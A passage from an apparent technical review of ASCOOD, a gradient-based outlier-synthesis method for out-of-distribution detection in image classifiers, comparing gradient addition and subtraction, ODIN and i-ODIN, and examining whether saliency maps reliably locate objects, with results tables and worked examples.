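| 5% | 56.34 / 88.32 | 51.55 / 89.07 | 42.96 / 91.56 | 44.59 / 91.37 |
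| 10% | 47.94 / 89.75 | 50.07 / 88.96 | 40.76 / 91.86 | 42.11 / 91.56 |
| 100% | 48.45 / 89.14 | 48.73 / 89.37 | 43.00 / 91.32 | 40.94 / 91.77 |

Neither gradient gives consistently better detection scores, and most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs. So the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret identified seems to do little harm here. The shared part of the logit gradients may be small in these networks, or it may change which pixels are selected without affecting detection much on these two datasets. The detection scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

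Regmi gives the best α as 1 for the logit gradient and 0.1 for the probability gradient, which is odd because the probability gradient is usually much smaller. It contains the factor p_c(1 − p_c), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 at a probability of 99%. If G_c − Ḡ is about as long as G_c, the logit version changes the pixels at least 40 times as much as the probability version, and about 1,000 times as much at 99%. Another passage of the supplement gives α as 0.1 for the logit gradient too, which would reduce these ratios to 4 and 100. In either case, the two versions detect OOD inputs about equally well despite changing the images by very different amounts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both work by destroying the aircraft.

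### Addition and subtraction on aircraft and cars

The direct comparison changes only how the outliers are made. The first row below is a plain classifier with the scores Regmi normally uses for ASCOOD on these datasets, NNGuide for Aircraft and Relation for Car. Cells again show FPR@95 and AUROC on fine-grained OOD inputs.

| Training | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 52.23 / 85.13 | 56.25 / 86.77 |
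| Outliers from shuffling selected pixels | 47.98 / 83.87 | 63.84 / 85.38 |
| Outliers from subtraction | 50.15 / 83.64 | 60.20 / 86.27 |
| Outliers from addition | 47.94 / 89.75 | 40.76 / 91.86 |

On Car, addition accepts 19 percentage points fewer OOD images than subtraction. The spread between runs is only one or two points, so the difference is real. On Aircraft, the 2.2-point gap in FPR@95 could be chance because the spread is about five points, but the six-point gap in AUROC is far larger than its spread of about one point.

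Subtracting the gradient gives a lower AUROC than the plain classifier on both datasets, even though the networks trained with subtraction also have standardised features. Adding the gradient without standardising the features gives an AUROC of 88.73% on Aircraft and 90.21% on Car, well above subtraction with standardised features. So on this measure the direction of the step matters more than whether the features are standardised.

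Addition also gives better classification accuracy, 89.61% against 87.43% on Aircraft and 94.20% against 93.59% on Car.

The results for conventional OOD inputs, such as textures and scenes, are mixed. On Aircraft, addition has the lower FPR@95 (0.55% against 1.30%). On Car, subtraction does better (2.00% against 4.28%), and with a spread of about half a point, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. All of these error rates are low, so the difference matters little in practice.

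*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* claims to be the first to show that adding gradient values makes effective outliers while subtracting them does not. Its evidence that subtraction fails comes from two fine-grained datasets and one step size, α = 0.1. The paper does not test subtraction on Waterbirds, where the step is up to 3,000 times larger and the case for damaging the object is strongest.

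### Does the higher logit explain the advantage?

Regmi argues that a large enough step ruins the object whether one adds or subtracts the gradient. Subtracting it lowers the true-class logit, so the classifier's prediction is already uncertain and training on the result teaches it little. After addition, the classifier still assigns the ruined object to its original class, and training corrects that mistake.

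One could check this by recording the logit before and after each alteration. Regmi reports detection rates, accuracies, feature plots and histograms of confidence on real images, but no logits for the altered images, so the rise in the logit is inferred from the first-order formula.

At α = 0.1 the first-order formula may well hold, since the step is small. But a step that small may leave the aircraft or car looking intact, which puts the first half of the argument in doubt. On Waterbirds, a step of 300 could easily ruin a bird, but the formula gives little information about the logit at that distance.

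The argument also assumes that a lower true-class logit means more uncertainty, which is not always true. If the logits for "waterbird" and "landbird" are 2 and 0, lowering the first by 4 gives −2 and 0, and the classifier assigns 88% probability to "landbird". The penalty for this outlier is the same as for one that gets 88% for "waterbird". With 90 types of aircraft, subtraction could likewise shift the probability to a similar type instead of spreading it out.

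There is another possible explanation, which follows from the formula but which no experiment has tested. Training asks for a high true-class logit on the image and a low one on the outlier. With subtraction,

z_c(x) − z_c(x − αG) ≈ α‖G‖²

so the network can satisfy both demands by making its gradient larger, that is, by becoming more sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels. With addition, a larger gradient makes matters worse, because the outlier's logit is then higher than the image's. The network has to flatten its response or learn to lower its confidence when an image goes beyond what real examples look like. That could help with unfamiliar aircraft, and it would work even if the outlier still showed a perfectly good aeroplane. Measuring the size of the gradients after each kind of training would be a simple test.

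Results on other datasets suggest that raising the logit is not essential. On CelebA, outliers made with Gaussian noise gave an FPR@95 of 42.62%, better than the 46.61% from adding the gradient, although noise has no inherent tendency to raise the logit. On Waterbirds, shuffling the selected 5% of pixels gave 13.21%, close to the 11.37% from addition. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds seems to come from disrupting the right pixels, and the direction of the change seems to add at most a couple of percentage points.

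On CIFAR-100, shuffling the selected pixels did much better than adding the gradient, with 29.90% against 39.23%. Regmi suspects that the gradient is less reliable on this dataset because the classifier is right only about 77% of the time. That cannot be the whole explanation, because shuffling also relies on the gradient to select pixels, and it produced the best result.

### Moving against the label

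Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, move in the opposite direction and get good outliers. They work with features instead of pixels. First they train an image encoder whose features line up with numerical representations of the class names, so that a diffusion model can turn a feature back into a picture. They then push each training feature v away from its true label in small steps:

v ← v + α · sign(∇_v loss)

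The loss is high when the true class gets a low probability, so raising the loss at each step lowers that probability. The sign function replaces every derivative with +1, −1 or 0. Liao and colleagues count the steps until the classifier changes its prediction and select the features that need the fewest, since these lie closest to the boundary between classes. They push the selected features across the boundary, continue for a set number of steps, and generate a picture from each result.

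On CIFAR-100 this gave an average FPR@95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD, which also generates its outliers with a diffusion model. On ImageNet-100 the difference was smaller, 35.37% compared with 38.76%.

These results are compatible with the comparison on aircraft and cars, because the diffusion model turns each altered feature into a new, realistic picture instead of leaving a distorted photograph. But they are evidence against the idea that lowering the true-class score makes an outlier too easy. In ASCOOD's loss, a feature on the boundary between two of CIFAR-100's hundred classes, with a probability of 50% for each, would have a penalty of log 100 − log 2 = 3.9, out of a maximum of 4.6. The classifier can still learn a lot from such an example, even though the true class is no longer ahead.

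The published results do not show which direction is better overall. On CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues' method accepts 5.1% of the texture images used as OOD data, compared with 53.06% for ASCOOD, but on ImageNet-100 it accepts 51.88%, compared with 25.20% for ASCOOD. The experiments also have different baselines, since a plain classifier scored by its largest softmax probability accepts 79.35% of the textures in Liao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments and 61.89% in Regmi's.

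### Adding the gradient at test time

ODIN, the score that ASCOOD uses on Waterbirds and CelebA, adds a form of the gradient to images at test time. It starts by dividing all the logits by a temperature T, which evens out the probabilities. Logits of 10 and 8 give 88% for the first class, but with T = 10 they become 1 and 0.8 and give 55%. If S is the largest probability after this division, ODIN alters the image to

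x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

and computes S again. To first order, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The method relies on this rise being larger for familiar images than for OOD ones. ASCOOD's gradient step changes each pixel value in proportion to its derivative, but the sign function makes ODIN change the background just as much as the object.

Regmi's variant, i-ODIN, changes the image only where the derivatives are largest. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports that the best version changes a single colour value in the image, such as the red value of one pixel. The paper presents i-ODIN as a substantial improvement on ODIN in hard cases, but that improvement should be judged against the two scores in the first columns below, which leave the image unchanged. Temperature scaling only divides the logits by a temperature. Tiny ImageNet is a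 collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Familiar images, OOD images | Largest softmax probability | Temperature scaling | ODIN | i-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 53.08 / 87.19 | 55.81 / 87.17 | 77.00 / 82.18 | 61.33 / 86.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 43.27 / 88.87 | 46.11 / 89.00 | 75.38 / 83.55 | 50.20 / 88.96 |
| Car, other cars | 58.17 / 87.12 | 57.47 / 87.74 | 64.78 / 86.41 | 58.21 / 87.80 |
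| Aircraft, other aircraft | 63.79 / 80.53 | 61.72 / 82.07 | 54.55 / 86.23 | 51.81 / 86.21 |
| Waterbirds, empty scenes | 60.41 / 77.18 | 60.37 / 77.19 | 100.00 / 84.88 | 60.38 / 77.19 |

On CIFAR-10, i-ODIN has a much lower FPR@95 than ODIN but a higher one than either of the scores that don't perturb the image. On Waterbirds, its results are practically identical to those of temperature scaling. On Aircraft, the apparent exception, i-ODIN does almost the same as the largest raw logit, which is computed on the unperturbed image and gives 52.00% and 85.99%. A high temperature could explain this match, because S then ranks images by how far their largest logit is above their average logit.

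i-ODIN most likely improves on ODIN because it no longer changes the full image, and the one colour value it still changes has almost no effect, though this is an inference. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. Even if the largest derivative is 20 times the average, changing that value alone raises log S by less than 1% of what ODIN's change would. The standard benchmark tries values of 0.0014 and 0.0028 for ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both are smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps. Running i-ODIN with ε = 0 and the same temperature would settle this, but Regmi does not report that test.

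Perturbing the full image is not always harmful. On Waterbirds, ODIN's AUROC is almost eight points higher than i-ODIN's, although ODIN's FPR@95 is 100%. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* acknowledges that i-ODIN brings no improvement when there are only two classes.

### Changing the prediction without changing the object

A step along the gradient can reverse a prediction while the picture looks the same, because a large number of tiny effects add up. Take a 224 by 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, and suppose the derivatives of the true-class logit have an average size of 0.01. Move every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that lowers the logit. To first order it falls by

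(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 = 5.9

This lowers the "waterbird" logit from 2 to −3.9 and leaves the "landbird" logit at 0, so the classifier switches from "waterbird" to "landbird", with 98% confidence. Nobody looking at the picture would notice the change. Such an input is called an adversarial example.

The same arithmetic applies to α = 0.1 on Aircraft or Car, where each image measures 448 by 448 pixels and has 602,112 values. If every derivative had a size of 0.01, adding 0.1 · G would move each value by 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, and raise the logit by about 6.0 to first order. The classifier's output would change noticeably without a noticeable change to the aircraft, so a change in the logit is not evidence that the invariant feature has gone.

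Adversarial training is meant to make networks resistant to such changes. It alters each training image to raise the loss as much as possible while changing no pixel value by more than ε, then trains on the result. To first order, the worst alteration raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, so training penalizes sensitivity to every pixel.

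Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a toy model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show how adversarial training changes which features a classifier relies on. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that one strong input equals the label, −1 or 1, in 90% of cases, and that 1,000 weak inputs each equal 0.05 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak inputs gives the right label 94% of the time, so ordinary training relies heavily on them. But an attacker who shifts each weak input by 0.1 against the label reverses their average signal, and the sum is then right only 6% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong input. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong input, and the gradient concentrates there instead of spreading over the weak ones.

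In photographs, the strong inputs tend to be things people can see, such as an object's outline. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow visible features like edges, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Large steps along the gradients of the adversarially trained networks can also make an image look like a member of another class.

If the gradient for "waterbird" looked like a waterbird, adding it would probably make the bird clearer, and ASCOOD would train the classifier to be uncertain about an excellent example of the class. Subtracting the gradient would then be the better way to remove the bird. For ASCOOD to work, the gradient must be largest on the object, so that it changes the right pixels, but its pattern must not look like the object, so that adding it damages those pixels.

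## Whether the gradient finds the object

ASCOOD's gradient step is meant to damage the object, so the largest gradient values need to lie there. The published experiments test this only indirectly. On Waterbirds, scrambling pixels selected using the gradient works better than scrambling random ones, but on some other datasets the choice of pixels matters little. Experiments on other images give two reasons to doubt that the gradient finds the object. The gradient of an ordinarily trained network can be large where there is no evidence for the class. Also, if a network relies on the background, even an accurate saliency map will highlight the background.

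### From sensitivity to the object

The argument for perturbing high-gradient pixels has three steps:

1. The gradient is large at the pixels to which the network is most sensitive.
2. The network is most sensitive to the pixels that carry the invariant feature.
3. So the gradient is large on the object.

For small changes to single pixel values, the first step is true by definition. The second is a claim about what the network has learned and could be false. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* states the third directly, without a derivation, saying that G "assigns larger magnitudes to invariant pixels and smaller ones to environmental pixels".

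A spurious correlation undermines the second step. In the toy regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, the best fit gave the cow a weight of 0.09 and the grass 0.91. In a linear model the weights are the gradient, so a method that perturbs the input with the larger gradient would change the grass and leave the cow unchanged.

### The advantage of a small object

Photographs differ from that regression because the object usually covers fewer pixels than the background. Suppose an image has N pixel values, a bird covers 10% of them, and the logit is

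z = a · (average over the bird) + b · (average over the background)

The derivative is a/(0.1N) = 10a/N for each value on the bird and b/(0.9N) ≈ 1.1b/N for each value on the background. If a and b are equal, the gradient is nine times as large on the bird. If b is five times a, the gradient is still 1.8 times as large on the bird. The top 10% of values would then all lie on the bird, even though the logit depends far more on the background.

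Real networks do more than average colours, but when the same total influence is spread over more pixels, each pixel still tends to have less of it. ASCOOD could therefore select the object's pixels even when the network relies heavily on the background. The same saliency map would mislead anyone who used it to check for that reliance.

The advantage is reversed when the spurious feature is small. If a hospital's tag covers 1% of an X-ray, a diseased area covers 10%, and the logit depends equally on the average of each, the gradient is ten times as large at each pixel of the tag as at each pixel of the diseased area.

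### Pretrained features

One reply to the worry about spurious correlations is that the Waterbirds networks are pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so the networks probably have features that respond to birds before training on Waterbirds begins.

This helps, but it is not always enough. Sagawa and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, and their standard network still misclassified four in ten images in the group where it did worst.

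A background bias can arise even if the pretrained features never change. Suppose an image's features are the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background, and 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The average waterbird then has 0.95 of the water part and 0.05 of the land part, while the average landbird has the reverse. The difference between the two averages is

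(waterbird − landbird) + 0.90 · (water − land)

A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest average therefore also uses the background. Zohrabi and colleagues designed SPROD to correct this kind of skew, and it works with a fixed feature extractor.

Pretraining is also no help on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where ASCOOD trains its networks from scratch.

### Training that penalises the background

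A second reply is that ASCOOD corrects the network during training. Outliers that show a lake with a perturbed bird push the network to rely more on the bird, which should move the gradient towards the bird and improve later outliers.

The same process can also make the network favor the background over the object. Suppose a network has one bird cue and one water cue, and each outlier lacks whichever cue has the larger gradient. Training weakens the cue that remains in the outliers, so the cue that starts ahead increases its lead, whether it is the bird or the water. If the water cue starts ahead, the outliers contain only the bird, and training weakens the bird cue.

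The ordinary classification loss counteracts this, because the network can't classify waterbirds on land correctly without using the bird cue. A bird's small size also helps, because the bird only has to have a larger gradient per pixel than the background, not a larger total influence. So the process may usually go in the right direction on Waterbirds, depending on how training begins.

One could test whether the gradient finds the object by tracking where the selected pixels lie from the first epoch to the last. Regmi shows four altered Waterbirds images and says that the birds have visibly changed, but all four come from late in training.

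### Shuffling selected pixels and random pixels

The best evidence that the gradient selects useful pixels comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. Regmi made outliers by shuffling either the pixels the gradient selects or the same number of random pixels. The table gives FPR@95, in percent, on the empty Waterbirds scenes, with the spread between runs.

| Share of pixels shuffled | Selected by the gradient | Random |
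|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.21 ± 1.24 | 19.48 ± 1.18 |
| 10% | 14.80 ± 0.19 | 24.32 ± 2.09 |
| 15% | 17.63 ± 3.78 | 28.71 ± 2.45 |
| 20% | 20.91 ± 1.20 | 30.23 ± 3.79 |
| 30% | 28.02 ± 1.76 | 32.43 ± 3.45 |
| 100% | 45.16 ± 2.75 | 45.16 ± 2.75 |

Both columns have the same number of pixels altered in the same way, so the difference comes from which pixels are shuffled. At 10% the difference is 9.5 points, well beyond the spread, so the gradient clearly carries some information about which pixels to damage.

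The selection does not have to be very accurate to have this advantage. Suppose the bird covers 20% of the image and the method shuffles 10% of the pixels. Random selection would disturb about 10% of the bird and 10% of the background. A perfect selection would disturb half of the bird and none of the background. A selection with only half of its pixels on the bird would disturb 25% of the bird and about 6% of the background, which is better than random on both counts.

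Shuffling a random 5% of pixels already gives an FPR@95 of 19.48%, against 60.41% for the plain classifier, although standardised features and a different detection score may account for part of that improvement. Selecting the pixels by gradient lowers FPR@95 by a further six points.

The experiment also can't show whether the gradient locates the bird or something that tends to coincide with it. Waterbirds images are composites, and pasting a bird onto a new scene can leave abrupt edges around it. A simple edge detector, or a rule that selects pixels near the centre of the image, might pick out many of the same pixels as the gradient. Comparing the gradient with these methods would be a harder test than comparing it with chance.

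Shuffling favours pixels with positive gradients, while gradient addition ignores the gradient's sign when it ranks values. The shuffling results are therefore only indirect evidence about the values that gradient addition selects.

The advantage is smaller on other datasets. Each cell below gives FPR@95 for selected pixels, then for random pixels. The CelebA figures are for spurious OOD inputs and the CIFAR figures for conventional ones.

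| Share of pixels shuffled | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.27 / 52.79 | 32.47 / 35.05 | 8.88 / 9.17 |
| 10% | 50.34 / 55.05 | 29.90 / 34.15 | 8.09 / 8.67 |
| 15% | 51.39 / 55.41 | 32.15 / 35.60 | 7.84 / 10.28 |

On CelebA, the gap at 5% is well beyond the spread of about 1.4 points, but the gaps at 10% and 15% are not much larger than the spread. At 20% and 30%, the supplement gives the same figures for selected and random pixels, including the spreads. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and those rows cannot be used to compare the two methods.

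On CIFAR-100, selecting pixels by saliency helps by four points at 10%, but at 20% random pixels do slightly better (34.18% against 35.43%). On CIFAR-10, random pixels give the best result, 7.69% at 20%. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* notes that random shuffling is enough for good detection on this easier dataset.

CelebA is a poor test of whether the map finds the object, because the label depends on hair colour. Shuffling grey pixels among other grey pixels leaves the hair grey, so even if the map outlined the hair perfectly, shuffling those pixels might not remove the feature that defines the class.

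### Keeping some of the gradient or all of it

A different ablation varies the kept share in gradient addition. These are again FPR@95 figures for the empty Waterbirds scenes.

| Share of gradient values kept | α fixed at 30 | α falling from 300 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.41 ± 2.52 | 14.50 ± 0.37 |
| 10% | 17.26 ± 1.19 | 11.37 ± 0.42 |
| 30% | 18.18 ± 1.13 | 11.74 ± 1.19 |
| 100% | 17.29 ± 1.65 | 13.92 ± 1.38 |

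With α fixed, keeping all the values does as well as keeping the largest 10%, so the smaller 90% make no difference to detection at this step size. This isn't evidence against the gradient, because addition changes each value in proportion to its gradient. If the gradient is concentrated on the bird, the background barely changes even without a mask.

The result also does not show that the gradient is concentrated on the bird, because every gradient has a largest 10%, wherever those values lie. If the gradient were normally distributed random noise, the largest 10% of its values by magnitude would still account for 44% of the sum of squares, and so 44% of the first-order rise in the logit.

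With the falling step size, the mask lowers FPR@95 by about 2.5 points, probably because the step is up to ten times as large early in training, so even small gradient values can visibly change the lake. This fits the advice in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* to use the mask when spurious correlations are strong.

The results for aircraft and cars are harder to explain by location. On Car, FPR@95 is 46.24% with 1% of the values kept, 40.76% with 10%, 44.55% with 20% and 43.00% with all of them. If the share kept mattered because it determined how much of the car was damaged, FPR@95 would probably change more smoothly. Aircraft has a similar dip at 10%, with a spread of about five points. Regmi did not shuffle random pixels on either dataset, so the fine-grained experiments don't directly compare selected pixels with random ones.

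### What noise reveals

ASCOOD achieved its best result on CelebA with Gaussian noise, which alters the whole image and needs no saliency map, so finding the hair was not necessary for that result.

On Waterbirds, noise did much worse, and its best result, 36.48%, was worse even than shuffling a random 30% of the pixels. Regmi attributes this to damage to the background, which is plausible because shuffling 30% of the pixels leaves the other 70% unchanged. But noise differs from gradient addition in the direction and size of each change as well as its location, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of location.

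With very weak noise, at a level of 0.01, FPR@95 rose to 77.37% on Waterbirds and 76.83% on CelebA, both much worse than for the plain classifiers. The outliers were probably so close to the originals that training on them taught the networks to be unsure about familiar images.

Gradient addition would have a similar problem if it consistently missed the bird. The classifier would be trained to be uncertain about intact birds on damaged lakes, and there is no obvious reason this would help it reject clean, empty lakes. The FPR@95 of 11.37% on those scenes is therefore indirect evidence that the gradient damages the birds enough to help, though it does not show how much of the damage falls on them.

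### Measuring the overlap

Outlines of the birds in Waterbirds already exist, so it is easy to measure directly how much the selected pixels overlap with them. The ablations Regmi reports do not include this measurement.

Two simple measures would do. Precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the bird. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both the selection and the outline by the number in at least one of them. If the bird covers 20% of the image and the method selects 10%, the possible results include:

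| Selection | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 7% |
| Half on the bird | 50% | 20% |
| Entirely on the bird | 100% | 50% |

The selection here is half the size of the bird, so its IoU can't exceed 50% even if every selected pixel is on the bird. Precision is more useful for ASCOOD, but it should be compared with the bird's share of the image. A precision of 50% is well above chance if the bird covers 5% of the image, but no better than chance if it covers half.

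It would help to report precision separately for birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. If it were high only on mismatched backgrounds, the average would hide a failure on most of the training images.

### Two ways to miss the object

A low overlap could occur because the map misses what the network uses, or because the network uses the background and the map correctly shows this. The table shows what each combination would mean for ASCOOD.

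| The network relies on | The gradient is largest on | Problem | ASCOOD damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | The bird | None | The bird |
| The bird | The water | The map misses what the network uses | The water |
| The water | The water | The network uses the background | The water |
| The water | The bird | Both | The bird |

ASCOOD can work when both problems occur together, as in the earlier calculation, where the background had five times the influence but the bird had the larger gradient. A person using saliency to look for bias would instead want a biased network's map to highlight the water.

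We can distinguish the two causes by changing the image, but not from the overlap alone. In the Waterbirds dataset, we can paste the same bird onto water and then onto land. If the prediction changes with the background, the network uses the background, whatever the map highlights. Pasting different birds onto the same lake similarly shows whether the network uses the bird.

### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

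Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large gradients mark the pixels that are informative about the label. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares networks trained on images that retain only some of their pixels:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive result means pixels with large gradients are more useful for predicting the label than those with small ones. Shah and colleagues found that, on four image benchmarks, the gradients of normally trained networks could fail this test badly, while those of adversarially trained networks passed.

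DiffROAR does not distinguish objects from backgrounds. A gradient that highlighted the lakes in Waterbirds could score highly, because lakes predict the label. A low score is more worrying, since it means the gradient does not favour informative pixels of any kind.

Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the location of the evidence is known. Each image has two blocks, one with a handwritten digit that determines the class and one with a pattern that carries no information. The digit can be in the top or bottom block. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the digit. They also prove, for a simplified version of the data, that the gradients of ordinary networks with one hidden layer fail to pick out the block that contains the signal.

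A small example, simpler than the one in the paper, shows how this can happen. Represent a digit of one class by 1, a digit of the other class by −1, and the meaningless pattern by 0. The function

z = u_top + u_bottom

classifies every image correctly by its sign. Its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, so it gives both blocks the same score. Replacing the digit with 0 removes all the evidence, while the other block is already 0 and contributes nothing. The gradient is large on the empty block because a digit *could* appear there, and the network would respond if it did.

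Waterbirds networks may have the same problem. The training procedure crops and flips the images at random, so a bird can appear in many positions, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A network that relied only on birds could still be sensitive to a patch of water, because making the patch slightly more birdlike would change the logit. The saliency map would then wrongly suggest that the network relies on the water.

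The better results for adversarially trained networks are of limited use to ASCOOD, because adding a gradient that looks like the bird could make the bird clearer.

### Planted features

Researchers can also ensure they know what a network uses by planting a feature in its training data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) reassign labels to weaken their connection to the original images, then add a feature, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label.

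In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and completely random new labels, a classifier that ignores the watermark will get no more than 50% of new images right on average. If a network gets nearly all of them right, it must be using the watermark. A good map should then give the watermark's pixels most of the score. If it doesn't, the network's use of other pixels can't explain the failure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found several deficiencies in saliency maps under these conditions and recommend testing new attribution methods against known answers before using them.

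In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted spurious signals. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

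A saliency map can locate a visible tag more easily than a blur, partly because the tag occupies only a few pixels. A blur affects the whole background, and its influence may be spread so thinly that no pixel stands out. Even if the map highlights the background, a viewer could not tell whether the network responded to the blur or to the scenery.

The same study found that attribution methods could make a network appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not. So a map that highlights either a waterbird or the water behind it does not establish whether the network is biased.

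### Comparison with radiologists

When data has not been planted, researchers often compare saliency maps with regions that people have marked. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. They measured IoU and the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the marked region. Because experts' outlines differ, they also had other radiologists mark the same images.

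Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas of disease and those with complicated shapes. This is unsurprising because Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, and it does not contradict the argument that small objects tend to have larger pixel gradients. The seven methods did not include the raw input gradient, which ASCOOD uses.

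Grad-CAM also located disease better in images where the network was more confident. This weakly supports Regmi's expectation that the gradient becomes a better guide as the classifier improves. The support is weak because the comparison is between images in trained networks rather than between stages of training.

Unlike the tests with planted features, this comparison cannot show why a map highlights the wrong area. If a map highlights a patient's shoulder instead of the diseased lung, the method may have missed what the network used, or the network may have learned to diagnose from the shoulder. One way to investigate is to cover each area in turn and see which affects the diagnosis.

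## Whether saliency maps depend on the model and stay stable

A saliency map may highlight a bird because the network has learned to recognise birds, or because almost any network would produce a similar map from that photograph. Replacing the learned weights with random ones helps to tell these cases apart, because a map that depends on what the network learned should change. Raw gradients pass this test, but pure noise would too. Raw gradients are also less stable than the predictions they describe, since two nearly identical images can get the same prediction but very different maps.

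### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compute a map for an image using a trained network. They then randomise the weights of the output layer, compute the map again, and continue down through the network layer by layer until no learned weights remain. They also randomise one layer at a time, keeping the learned weights in the others, to find out which layers a map depends on. A map that stays the same throughout cannot help find faults in what the network has learned.

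They ran this test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. They repeated the test with smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
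- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map

To check these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. For example, Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

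Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute values of the scores kept much of their order. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, like a white digit on a black background, and we multiply the image separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers that are positive and negative equally often. Both products are 0 at the same 80% of pixels, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is 0.98, while that of their signed values is 0. The absolute values are similar only because both products share the same image.

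Which of the two results matters depends on how one uses the map. A person looking at a greyscale map sees only the absolute values and could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Chaszczewicz notes that a good numerical score does not solve this problem if people judge maps by eye. For ASCOOD, both the size and the sign of the values matter.

### Random labels

The other test of Adebayo and colleagues changes the training data but not the training procedure. They shuffle the labels of the training images, then train a new network until its answers match the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. The network can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than chance. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map does not explain how the images relate to their labels or, in their example,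 how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially in this test too. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many signs changed in integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the digit remained easy to see, especially on MNIST, where the background is zero.

### Edges without learning

Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but it often outlines the object in a photograph, so a viewer may accept its output as an explanation. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output.

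Even raw gradients can highlight edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one convolutional layer, and a one-dimensional version makes the reason clear. Give each unit three arbitrary weights, so that unit *i* computes

u_i = 0.5 · x_(i−1) − 0.8 · x_i + 0.6 · x_(i+1)

A ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the network's output is the sum over all units. The table shows six pixels from the middle of a longer row, with an edge between the third and fourth.

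| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u for the unit at this pixel | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

In uniform areas, dark or bright, all the units are active and the gradient is the sum of the weights, 0.3. At the edge one unit switches off, which changes the gradient of the three pixels that feed into it. The largest value is therefore next to the edge, even though the network has not been trained.

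In Waterbirds, pasting a bird onto a scene can leave a sharp outline. Large gradients along that outline may partly reflect how convolutional networks work rather than what this network has learned about birds. The raw gradient can still pass the randomisation test, because new weights would change the pattern along the outline.

### Why a map may stay the same

A saliency map may change little when the network's weights are randomised, even if the method that produced it depends on those weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The choice of task confounds the comparison, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns.

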